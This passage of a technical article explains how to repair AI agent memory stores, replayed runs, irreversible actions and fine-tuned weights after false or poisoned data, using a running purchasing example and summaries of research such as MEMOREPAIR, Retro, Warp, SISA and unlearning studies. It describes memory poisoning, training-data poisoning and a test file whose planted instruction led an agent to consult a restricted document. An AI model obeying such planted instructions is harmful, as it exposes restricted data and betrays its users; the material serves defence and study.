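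This method needs a fixed λ. If the firm instead sets a hard limit on total cost, the choice becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which is generally much harder to solve exactly. Someone also has to supply the values and costs. If the firm had given M1 a value of 1 instead of 3, rebuilding everything at λ = 0.5 would have totalled only 0.5, and the software would have left the note in quarantine.

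### How much the method recovered

Zhao and colleagues tested MEMOREPAIR on ToolBench, which contains records of agents using online tools, and MemoryArena, which contains long histories of preferences and past events. For comparison, they ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep/Graphiti, each with its own methods for updating and retrieving memories. After a deletion, correction or migration, these systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected set available to agents. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of later actions used invalid information.

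With MEMOREPAIR, both figures were 0%. This follows from how the method works, because it withdraws the whole affected set and the test gave it a complete provenance record. Simply deleting the affected set also scored 0%. The useful comparison is therefore how many artifacts the method brought back. The table shows the share of potentially repairable artifacts that agents could use again, and the cost compared with attempting every possible repair:

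| Benchmark and event | Attempting every repair | MEMOREPAIR | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

MEMOREPAIR recovered 91.1% to 94.3% of what full repair recovered, at 57% to 76% of the cost. A simpler program that ranked repairs by value per unit of cost did worse. After corrections on ToolBench, for instance, it recovered 41.2% at a relative cost of 0.62.

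In every test, more than half of the repairable artifacts stayed in quarantine even when the software attempted every repair. Deletions on MemoryArena were the worst case, because most descendants could be recalculated only from the deleted source. A firm that follows this procedure should expect to lose much of what it withdraws unless it can supply a corrected source.

The researchers also report a task score, on which MEMOREPAIR comes close to full repair. The score deducts one point for each affected artifact without a valid replacement and half a point for each stale version still available, then divides by the number of affected artifacts the task used. It doesn't measure whether agents finished their tasks. By this formula, doing nothing should lose exactly 1.5 times as many points as deleting everything, if the tasks used the same artifacts in both cases. In the reported results,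 the ratio ranges from 1.08 to 1.42, so the scores need explanation before anyone relies on them.

Checking only the format of replacements gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and testing them only on old tasks gave a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks let no stale replacement through. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even a replacement that passes every check may prove wrong in a later situation.

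### When links are missing

The 0% result depends on a complete record. To find out how much this matters, Zhao and colleagues deleted some of the influence links at random before starting the repair:

| Links missing | Affected artifacts still available | Later actions that used invalid information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

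A forward trace stops at the first missing link, so even a low rate of missing links can have a large effect. If each link independently has a 1% chance of being missing, the trace will fail to reach an artifact at the end of a 20-link chain with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Many systems don't record these links. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote skills for itself while working on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of hard command-line tasks. After each round, the agent turned its runs into new skills, with the old skills still in its context. Its success rate rose until the third round and then fell, ending only two points above the first round. The researchers identified and removed the harmful skills, but this recovered just 17% of the loss because later skills had inherited the same flawed reasoning.

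*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that, in that study, removing the harmful skills together with all their descendants recovered more, although some loss remained. Shang and colleagues say this cleanup can't be done in practice because existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in the context when the agent wrote a new one. They call the contamination irreversible and conclude that an agent has to test every skill before using it. Their own agent did this and finished 10 points above the best round of the version that didn't test its skills. They had only 89 tasks, divided into three groups, so these figures are rough.

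The experiment is good evidence against removing only the source, but it doesn't show that contamination is irreversible, since much of the difficulty comes from lacking a record that software could easily keep. Testing first also can't replace repair when nobody could have known about the problem. Before the faulty parts arrived, a test of M1 would have failed only if it checked the defect rate with a source other than X.

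### Cleaning a store by source or by content

A firm without a full provenance graph may still have recorded where each memory came from. *PurgeBench*, a benchmark from the creator of *memorywire*, tests what can be done with less information. It plants 30 false or hostile entries in a memory store, applies a cleaning procedure and scores the result. The entries belong to five classes, named direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. *memorywire* gives the formula for the score:

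```
score = harmonic mean(bad entries removed, useful memory kept)
        × resistance to the bad entries returning
```

The harmonic mean of two numbers is zero if either is zero. Doing nothing therefore scores zero because it removes no bad entries, and wiping the store scores zero because it keeps nothing useful.

The best of seven procedures removed every entry that came from an untrusted source. It scored 0.64 and eliminated four of the five classes. Scanning the text for suspicious content with detectors from the OWASP Agent Memory Guard project scored only 0.036. The detectors look for typical injection wording and leaked passwords, while the planted entries were plausible false statements.

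If the five classes are the same size, a procedure that eliminated four of them, kept all useful memories and let nothing return would score 0.89. The best procedure must therefore have lost points in some other way, but *memorywire* gives only the combined score. It also calls rollback effective without scoring it separately. The same person created the benchmark, the memory format and the recovery tool, and nobody else has audited the results.

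Removing entries by source works only if entries keep their source label each time they are rewritten. If the store lists the firm's own agent as the source of M1, removing everything from X's website leaves M1 in place. If the label is intact, the removal deletes M1, but also any true statement that came only from X.

Losing harmless memories seems to be a common problem. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested how well poisoned agents could repair their memory selectively, using 24 combinations of memory software, agent software and model. On average, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%.

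No automatic procedure could clean the fifth class in *PurgeBench*, the entangled entries mentioned in the first section, without losing the true part. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports the same difficulty without an attacker. An agent wrote a rule from its own experience, with one useful clause and one that came from irrelevant text in the task. It later cited the rule on 75 of 80 test questions and answered 56 of those correctly. Deleting the rule would have removed the useful clause too, and separating the two would have required a record of where each clause came from.

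If the true part of the entry has another source, the entry can be rewritten from its sound parents without cutting the text. For example, a note that says "X is certified and rarely ships faulty parts" can be rewritten from the registry entry and the corrected defect rate. If the true part exists nowhere else, a person has to review the entry. Saving one statement per entry from the start is a simpler precaution, because a later trace can then separate the certificate from the defect rate.

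### Copies that survive deletion

Quarantine deliberately keeps a copy of the bad datum. If the datum is also private, like Alice's door code, the firm may have to erase it completely, which an ordinary delete command often doesn't do. A database may leave the deleted text in unused parts of its file. Search indexes can keep the numerical form of a deleted memory, and backups keep everything. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

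In the test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker who had all the files and the current keys recovered 70 after an ordinary deletion. That is barely more than the 67 reported earlier as recovered when only the original messages were made unreadable.

Their system, LinEra, left none readable. It calculates each memory's encryption key from the keys of its parents. Destroying the key for D1 makes it impossible to calculate the key for E1, then for C1, S1 and M1. Every copy of these memories becomes unreadable, including those in old backups, without anyone having to find them. The method can't protect secrets repeated in another message or copied out of the system earlier.

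The key formula treats all parents as jointly required, like a product in a provenance polynomial. E2 would therefore become unreadable too, even though the registry supports it, and the agent would have to extract the certificate from D2 again.

LinEra counts everything in the model's context as a parent, so one deletion can erase many memories unrelated to the secret. If a memory comes from *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*f*. When the user deletes 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 100 messages has only a 37% chance.

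Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarized whole sessions with earlier summaries in its context, but only 3.8% when it worked on windows of four messages. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports that scores for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the smaller windows. Rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored answer quality in both cases and took one model call per affected session or window.

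The same arithmetic applies to quarantine, so small contexts also limit how much an engineer has to withdraw and rebuild.

Leftover copies differ in how much harm they can do. Text in an unused part of a database file is a risk if somebody steals the file, but an agent can't retrieve it. A copy in a search index or a cache can go straight back into a prompt. The survey describes MemCut, a benchmark that separately tests what a model can recover through normal retrieval and when given the surviving files directly.

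A repair is harder to test than an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a review of 683 papers, notes that one success is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas a repair has to hold everywhere the false information could become active again. The review found little research on repairing whatever was derived from the false information, or on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair.

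Restoring a backup can undo a repair long after it has finished. Suppose the firm's server fails in December and an engineer restores a copy of the memory store made before the faulty parts arrived. M1 is back in the store, with its recommendation of X and no mark against it. The survey's definition of a sound rollback requires the software to apply all later deletions and access restrictions to the restored copy. To do that, the firm has to keep its list of erased and quarantined artifacts outside the backup and apply it before any agent reads the store.

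## Replaying a run, and actions that cannot be undone

MEMOREPAIR rebuilds stored artifacts. Sometimes an engineer also needs to rerun part of the agent's work so that the agent makes its decisions again from corrected data.

Suppose the firm saved a copy of its memory store on 1 July, when it held 500 notes. The agent read D1 the next day. By October it has finished 200 more runs and saved 300 more notes, three of which descend from D1. The engineer could repair the store in four ways:

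| Method | Sound notes lost | Work to repeat | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | All 797 | None | Nothing |
| Rollback to 1 July | 297 | None | A copy older than the bad datum |
| Rollback, then replay of everything since | None, if the replay works | 200 runs | The copy and all later inputs |
| Selective replay | None, if the record is complete | The steps behind three notes | A provenance record and the saved inputs |

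A full reset is the only method that works when nobody knows where the bad datum came from or when it arrived. A rollback works only if the saved copy was made before the datum arrived. If the agent had already read the same false rate on another page in June, the copy from 1 July would contain it too.

### Undoing an intrusion

A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes together or not at all. The database can cancel a transaction until it *commits*, but some attacks come to light only afterward, when honest transactions may already have used the false data. *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) presents algorithms for this case. They find the transactions that depended on the malicious one, directly or through others, and restore only the damaged part of the database.

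Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, did this for a whole Linux computer. Their system, Retro, logs what each program reads and writes, and takes regular snapshots of the files. After a break-in, the administrator names the first hostile action. Retro then repairs the computer in three steps:

1. It restores the files that the hostile action changed.
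2. It reruns the legitimate programs that used those files, this time with the restored versions.
3. It does the same for any program whose inputs have changed as a result.

Retro skips rerunning a program if the data it used are the same as before. For example, an attacker may add an account to the password file, which Alice's computer reads when she logs in. Her login depends only on her own line in that file, so Retro doesn't need to repeat it. In one real attack, where the intruder changed the main password, Retro had to repair seven processes, function calls and files, compared with 724 without this check.

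Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten scenarios. Six needed no human help. In two, someone had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, users had to redo some work by hand. Recording slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day, with the lowest figures coming from a website for submitting conference papers. At 4 gigabytes a day, a 2-terabyte disk holds more than a year of logs, but Retro can't undo an attack once the logs have been deleted.

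*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the approach to websites. Its system, Warp, lets an administrator repair the damage from an attack without first finding the attack. Warp reruns old requests on software with the security patch applied. Requests that give the same result didn't exploit the flaw, but any that give a different result may have, so Warp repairs whatever they affected. Warp recovered from six attacks on MediaWiki, the software behind many wikis. It reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes a day.

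The purchasing firm could apply this idea by adding a rule that the agent must confirm a supplier's defect rate with a second source, then rerunning old purchases to see which ones change.

All these methods depend on identifying which action made which change. This is difficult on a busy server, where many requests run at once. *Ancora* (2025), a system for websites, therefore begins by isolating all the operations that a single malicious request triggered.

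### Replaying what an agent wrote to memory

*Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026), an unrefereed preprint, applies selective replay to an agent's memory. The software starts from inputs that someone has identified as bad and withdraws every stored item derived from them. It then reruns only the steps that wrote to memory, if it can give them clean inputs. Otherwise it restores a snapshot and reruns everything that came after it.

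Uyar argues that the repaired memory no longer depends on the bad inputs if four conditions hold:

- Anything that influences a later session passes through stored objects that the software tracks.
- The provenance record for those objects is complete.
- The list of suspected inputs includes every bad one.
- Replay is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same result.

The purchasing firm could easily fail to meet these conditions. If the buyer remembers S1 and types "use X again" next quarter, the influence has passed through a person's memory. If X repeated the false rate on a second website that nobody suspects, the third condition fails.

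The main test covered eight tasks, two kinds of memory and two kinds of attack, which gives 32 attacked histories. Each history went through six treatments, for 192 runs in total. A task had four sessions. The agent read a malicious file in the first and collected harmless information in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent remembered a sound fact. These are the results for attacks with an explicit instruction:

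| Method | Attack still works | Sound facts kept | Calls with separate notes | Calls with a rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Yes | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the bad input, or reset everything | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Withdraw descendants without replay | No | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback, then replay of everything since | No | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 75% | 9 | 17 |

Selective replay cut the number of model calls from 17 to 9 when the agent kept separate notes and retrieved them as needed. Without any repair, the agent still made eight calls, presumably for the two later sessions, so the repair itself may have taken about one call instead of nine.

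With a rolling summary, which the agent keeps rewriting, selective replay saved nothing. The software always classified rerunning the writing steps alone as unsafe and went back to the snapshot.

These 192 runs used fixed rules in place of a language model. Uyar also tested a language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on two of the tasks, three times each. In the travel task, a file contained an instruction to look up reimbursements in a restricted document. Without repair, the agent still followed that instruction in the third session. After the software withdrew four stored objects and reran two writing steps, the agent used the public policy and still remembered a $45 daily meal limit. All six repairs with Qwen2.5 worked, and the attack persisted in all six runs without repair.

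This was a very small test, and Uyar chose the two tasks from the setting where the method worked best. Live runs with rolling summaries were less stable. The agent could only search and read local files, so the test included nothing like O1.

### Choosing which steps to repeat

Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. It repairs a failed run and the memory store together, again starting from memories that somebody has already found to be faulty:

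1. The software builds a graph of memories, statements, plans, tool calls and answers from the agent's own record.
2. It traces forward from each faulty memory. It follows only recorded dependencies, because a step that merely came later may be unaffected.
3. It keeps any affected step that also has support from outside the affected set.
4. It makes a plan from fixed rules. The plan deletes the faulty memories, marks unsupported steps as invalid and selects the ones that the final answer needs.
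5. It reruns the selected steps in their original order, with the sound results as context.

One shopping case shows why the last step may have to include tool calls. The agent's memory listed store C's price for a product as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended store B at $66.95. Deleting the false price would have left the agent with no price for store C to compare. The software reran the price comparison, and the agent then chose store C. No other method in the test got this case right.

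The main benchmark had 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support, with GPT-4o as the model. The dependency-guided method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of them, compared with 77.3% for the next best method, in which a language model read the failed run and proposed a repair plan. The dependency-guided method also used 41.8% fewer model calls.

But many of its repairs didn't last. To test this, Wang and colleagues loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and repeated the final request. The failure came back in 26.6% of the cases that the dependency-guided method had repaired, compared with 12.1% for the judging model. Converting the percentages into cases gives this comparison:

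| Method | Correct after repair | Still correct when repeated | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory reset | 61 | 49 | 4.0 |
| Repair by a judging model | 116 | 102 | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 128 | 94 | 5.7 |
| The same, replaying every step | 126 | 117 | 24.0 |

The judging model did better on repairs that lasted, with 102 cases against 94. Replaying every step did best, but took about four times as many calls as selective replay. A firm that only wants to correct today's answer might choose differently from one whose agents will use the same memory for years.

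The gap between the two methods also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, dependency-guided repair had 100 lasting repairs and the judging model had 99. With Qwen3.6-27B, the counts were 93 and 74. Each figure comes from a single run.

Of the 34 failures that came back with GPT-4o, 25 involved stale memories: an earlier update had failed and left the old version in the store. A likely reason they came back is that the agent could answer correctly during the repair because the conversation still contained the newer fact, but that fact had not been written back to memory, so a fresh agent would have neither version.

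A second test used 50 tasks adapted from another benchmark, most of which had several faulty memories. Dependency-guided repair got 68.0% right, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, which traces causes through the log. In this test, only 5.9% of the dependency-guided repairs failed when repeated.

Neither test shows much about cleaning up derived memories. In the 150 cases, the software traced the faults to 143 derived memories, decided that 141 of these had independent support, and quarantined none.

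### The support rule and the purchasing example

The third step, the support check, is what separates this method from a plain forward trace. A statement survives if at least one piece of its direct evidence lies outside the affected set. Suppose D1 is a faulty memory, and the software treats E1, E2, C1 and S1 as statements:

| Artifact | Support outside the affected set | Result | Is that right? |
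|---|---|---|---|
| E1, the defect rate | None | Invalid | Yes |
| E2, the certificate | D2 | Kept | Yes |
| C1, the cost | E3 | Kept | No |
| S1, the summary | E3 | Kept | No |

The rule treats every piece of evidence as an alternative, which is right for E2. But C1 and S1 also need the defect rate, so every term in their polynomials contains D1.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is lenient. In their example, the rule keeps a plan that sets both a destination and a budget because one sound source supports the destination.

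The software would also keep M1. It keeps a derived memory if any path leads back to a sound source, and M1 leads back through S1 and E3 to the price list. Even without such a path, the software quarantines a derived memory only if it still contains a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number, date or status. M1, "Buy this part from X", contains no defect rate.

The result would be different for the order. The plan behind O1 depends on S1, and the software doesn't count one affected artifact as support for another, even if it has kept the first. It would therefore rerun the ordering step. But the model would receive the old S1 as sound context and would probably order from X again.

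Removing the support check did little harm on the benchmark. The method repaired 132 cases instead of 128, kept 98.6% of the harmless memories instead of all of them, and made 14% more model calls. For the purchasing firm, extracting the certificate again would cost far less than keeping S1. A better rule would follow the provenance polynomial.

### Why replaying a model differs from replaying a program

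Removing an attacker's work can change results that ought to stay the same, even though an ordinary program usually gives the same result for the same inputs. In one of Retro's tests, the attacker had created an account before the administrator created one for Alice. Replaying the administrator's command without the attacker's gave Alice a different user number, which would have meant repeating her whole session. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had to make Retro try her original number first.

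A language model varies much more, because it chooses tokens partly at random. Its output can vary even at a temperature of zero, where Lin and colleagues found 97% to 99.8% agreement. If a run makes 20 calls and each agrees independently at those rates, the whole run comes out the same between 54% and 96% of the time.

A new summary that the model writes from sound inputs is free of D1's influence, even if its wording differs from the original. For websites whose software behaves unpredictably, Chandra and colleagues likewise promise only that Warp will produce one of several possible repaired states, without the attack's effects but perhaps with unrelated changes. To limit those changes, Warp saves the results of unpredictable operations and reuses them during the replay. An agent system can do the same with saved model responses, as long as the prompt behind each response hasn't changed.

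Variation does make it harder to know when to stop replaying. Retro stops when a program's inputs are the same as before, but a rewritten summary will almost never match the old one word for word. Suppose X's true defect rate were 8%, so that X was still the right choice and the order could stand. An ordering step that reads the whole summary would run again because the wording had changed, but one that reads only a field containing the supplier's name would not, because its input would be the same.

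The recorded conversation can also stop making sense. Suppose the buyer read S1 and replied, "Fine, order 400 from them." In the replay S1 recommends Y, so "them" now refers to the wrong supplier. Warp has a similar problem when a user has edited a page that the attacker created. It marks the edit as a conflict and asks the user at the next login what to do. An agent system should also ask the buyer again, because the reply is a descendant of D1 and not independent evidence.

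The provider may also have retired the model. The engineer then has to use another, so the replay changes both the model and the inputs. Running the new model on the old inputs as well shows which differences come from the model.

Tool results also change over time. An investigation needs the original inputs, but a repair needs fresh data for anything that changes quickly. If the engineer rebuilds M1 for next quarter from old prices, the new note could be wrong on the day it is written. The record should show which results are old and which are new.

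### Agents that go back by themselves

Some recent systems let an agent return to an earlier point during a task. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its surroundings, such as files, so the agent doesn't remember creating a file that no longer exists. It also keeps information from earlier attempts so the agent doesn't repeat them.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool to call when it is making no progress or doubts an assumption. The agent must state a reason, and it returns to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong.

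Such lessons help an agent finish a task, but they can carry the influence of a bad datum past the rollback. Suppose the agent reads D1, tries to negotiate with Y and gives up. It then returns to a point before it read D1, but keeps the lesson that Y is too expensive compared with X. The page is no longer in its context, but the false defect rate still affects its decisions. The provenance record should list everything in the abandoned attempt as a parent of the lesson, so that a forward trace from D1 can find the lesson.

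### What to do about the order

None of these methods can take O1 back. In the method of Wang and colleagues, rerunning a tool that affects the outside world requires one of three things: surroundings that can be reset, as in a test system; an *idempotent* tool, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect, for example because the supplier ignores a second order with the same number; or a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for the old one.

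An order number would stop a replay from sending the same order to X twice. It wouldn't help if the agent chose Y during the replay, because the firm would then have two orders. Somebody has to deal with the first before the agent sends the second.

What a compensating action can achieve depends on what has happened since:

| Action | Later remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order not yet shipped | Cancel it | Perhaps a fee |
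| Parts delivered | Return them | Transport costs and lost time |
| Summary sent to a colleague | Send a correction | Decisions already made from it |
| Email telling X what Y charges | None | X knows Y's price |

Retro also uses the third kind of correction. If the attack changed what a user saw on screen, it emails the user the difference between the old output and the repaired one. The last row has no remedy because information can't be recalled. Chandra and colleagues note that Warp can't undo the theft of private data either, though it can help identify the people affected.

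Long business processes often use a pattern called a *saga*, which pairs each step with a compensating action. To reverse a run in which the agent reserved money, placed an order and booked a delivery, the software would cancel the delivery, then the order, then the reservation. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to plans that several agents carry out. It orders the compensations using a dependency graph and saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so that a step can be compensated many steps later, even if the agent that took it is no longer available.

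*POLAR* (2026) criticizes such systems because nobody can inspect the recovery path until after the action, and argues for working out the path beforehand. Before placing O1, for instance, the software could check whether X accepts cancellations and how long the firm has to cancel. If the deadline is two days and faults appear only when the parts arrive, cancelling isn't a real remedy for a false defect rate.

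### Holding an action back

Delaying an action is often easier than compensating for it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task like a database transaction. The task commits only if it meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the software reverses or compensates for what the agent has done.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes reversible changes in a private copy of the data and uses an outbox to hold actions that would leave the system. The software also tracks which results each action came from. For the purchasing agent, M1 would go into the private copy and O1 into the outbox. If somebody found the false rate before the commit, the software could discard both, and X would never receive an order.

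Agents working at the same time can also conflict. One agent may be ready to order while another, which started earlier, is still updating the same supplier's record. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) make the later transaction wait until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. They report that recovery from deliberately introduced faults improved and that the software itself added only microseconds of delay. The software held back irreversible actions that had been classified correctly, so someone still has to decide in advance which tools are irreversible.

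A delay helps only if somebody learns something during it. All the conditions for O1 might hold even though the defect rate was false, since the certificate was genuine and the agent had calculated the cost correctly, so holding the order overnight would change nothing. It would be more useful to require that every figure the choice depends on have a source other than the supplier who benefits. The order would then stay in the outbox, because the agent's record would show that E1 came only from X's website.

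The firm could also place a smaller order first. If it orders 20 parts from X and the true defect rate is 20%, there is a 79% chance that at least three will be faulty. At the advertised 2%, the chance is below 1%. Three faulty parts would therefore be strong evidence against the figure on D1, though the test would mean a delay and paying for the small order.

For the remaining cases, a person can approve the order. Suppose X charges 16,000 for 400 parts, of which 320 are good. Y would have charged 14,400 for 320 good parts, so the mistake costs 1,600 before any returns or delays. If an independent check costs 100, it saves money on average once more than one order in 16 contains a mistake of that size.

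The information an approver sees matters as much as the approval. A buyer who receives only S1 will read that X costs 40.82 per good part and Y costs 45, and will probably agree. The same buyer might object if the request showed the 2% and its only source, the supplier's own website.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents recover from mistakes. *UndoBench* (2026) scores recovery separately from skill at the task, since an agent may be good at one and poor at the other. Its tests run entirely in simulated software, so they don't cover cases where undoing an action depends on someone else, such as a supplier who must agree to cancel an order.

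## When the bad datum has been used for training

Hiding the note M1 in the memory store doesn't help if a model has already been fine-tuned on it. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes.

Suppose in September, before anyone knows about the faulty parts, the firm takes 500 notes from its memory store, including M1. It has a model write 20 question-and-answer pairs from each note, then fine-tunes its purchasing model on all 10,000 pairs. One pair from M1 might be "Who should supply the part?" with the answer "Supplier X". The fine-tuned model can now recommend X without retrieving M1, so it will keep doing so after an engineer quarantines the note.

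### One artifact with 10,000 parents

Training merges all the examples into a single set of weights. As Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, point out, weights don't link back to the training data by default. The provenance graph therefore has to treat them as one artifact, W, whose parents are the original model, B, and every training example:

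```
W = B · T1 · T2 · … · T10000
```

Twenty of these examples come from M1 and so from D1. Setting D1 to zero makes W zero, along with everything the new model has written since, even an unrelated email about the holiday rota. A backward trace is no more useful, because it leads from any bad answer to all 10,000 examples.

The formula is too strict, since a model trained without those 20 pairs would probably have written much the same email. But the graph can't show which outputs would have been different. The firm can at least return to the old model straight away, then check what the new one wrote, starting with anything about X or the part. To find those outputs, it needs a record of which model version produced each one.

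### Where training data come from

Few training sets have a history as simple as this one. *Post-training* covers the stages after a model's initial training on a very large body of text. Developers build most post-training datasets by filtering, rewriting and merging older ones. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes data made entirely from scratch as scarce. Many dataset creators don't list all their sources, so other researchers have tried to reconstruct them.

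Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used documentation to trace the sources of datasets. They started with 83 widely used datasets and had language models read the descriptions, papers and blog posts about each one. For every source, the models recorded how the dataset used it, a confidence level and the supporting evidence. The software dropped any source that was newer than the dataset and sent doubtful cases to a person. It then repeated the process for each source, ending with 430 datasets and 971 links.

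In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the examples were duplicates from overlapping sources. The highest share was 46.48%, in open-instruct-v1. Test questions had also spread between datasets. Omni-MATH is a benchmark of difficult maths problems, and developers who want to use it as a test should keep it out of their training data. Caco-1.3M doesn't list Omni-MATH as a source, but it inherited 37.95% of the benchmark's questions from two other datasets.

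Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, compared the data themselves. They studied datasets for a kind of training in which a model practises on problems whose answers software can check. Their method has three steps:

1. It computes a hash of every problem and goes through the datasets in order of date, to see where each problem first appeared.
2. For problems without an exact match, it searches for ones with a similar meaning, and a person checks the results.
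3. If too many problems are still unmatched, the researchers look for missing sources and start again.

One study traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million examples to 20 original sources. It also found 36,148 examples that closely matched questions in maths benchmarks. This may be an undercount, because it includes only matches that were at least 90% similar.

Leaked test questions are easy to recognise, so they show how far an item can spread from one dataset to the next. A false claim could spread the same way without anyone knowing to look for it.

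Neither method would connect the firm's 20 pairs to D1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't find a source that a dataset's creator left out or concealed. Text matching would fail because M1 shares so little wording with D1. The firm can avoid the problem by recording each pair's two parents, the note and the model that wrote the pair. The model matters because, as Hohensinner and colleagues warn, training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

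### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights. If the firm has kept B, it can remove the 20 pairs, or replace them with pairs that recommend Y, and repeat the fine-tuning. D1 then has no influence on the new weights. This should be affordable with 10,000 short examples. If the developer had used the bad datum in the model's initial training, it would have to repeat that training and every later stage.

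Retraining fully removes the influence of bad data only if the engineer removes every bad example. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Finding 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining without them was not enough to remove the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the undetected examples teach the new model the same bad behaviour.

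Following parent links would find all 20 pairs. Searching the firm's pairs for the false defect rate would find none of them, and searching for X's name could miss a pair that refers to "our usual supplier".

### Training in shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, a way to retrain with less computation. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, or *shards*, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers by vote. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

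With 20 shards, one bad example affects one model. If the engineer has to remove 20 variants that the developer placed at random, a given shard escapes each variant with a probability of 0.95 and all of them with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of affected shards is therefore

```
20 · (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8
```

For the firm's 10,000 examples, this is the expected amount of retraining if the engineer removes all the bad ones together:

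| Bad examples | Shards affected if placed at random | Examples to retrain on | If all are in one shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 499 | 499 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 6,395 | 480 |
| 60 | 19.1 | 9,479 | 440 |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of deletions is less than three times the number of shards. With 20 shards, that limit is 60 deletions, and the table shows that by then almost every model needs retraining.

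The last column shows the benefit of grouping examples by origin. For personal data, Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the people most likely to ask for deletion. The firm could keep all pairs from the same note, or from notes with the same original source, in one shard.

Grouping could also limit the damage before anyone notices it. With random placement, about 13 of the 20 models would have trained on at least one pair from M1, so X could win the vote if one pair were enough to sway a model. If all 20 pairs were in one shard, they could sway only one vote. However, voting works much better for choosing between X and Y than for writing a summary, and the firm would have to run 20 models instead of one.

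SISA also divides each shard into slices. The developer adds the slices to training one at a time and saves a checkpoint before each, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the bad example was added. If a single bad example is equally likely to be in any slice, this saves at most a third of the work on average. It would save more for a recent note if the firm added its notes in date order, because that note would be in one of the last slices.

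Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each. On records of shoppers' purchases, retraining after eight deletions was 4.63 times as fast as starting again. On pictures of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast after 18 deletions. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast after 39 deletions, and top-five accuracy (how often the right category is among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 points.

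The loss was much smaller when each model started from one already trained on other data. In one such test with ten shards, it was under one point by the same measure. This is closer to the firm's situation, because the firm is fine-tuning an existing model, but all these tests involved sorting items into categories, not writing text.

### Unlearning without retraining

*Approximate unlearning* means changing the existing weights to try to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Some methods continue training on the good examples. Others reverse the training steps for the bad ones, or weaken the weights that most affect the model's output on them.

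Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training's computing time. They used two models, an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters that they trained to judge film reviews. In most tests, they poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

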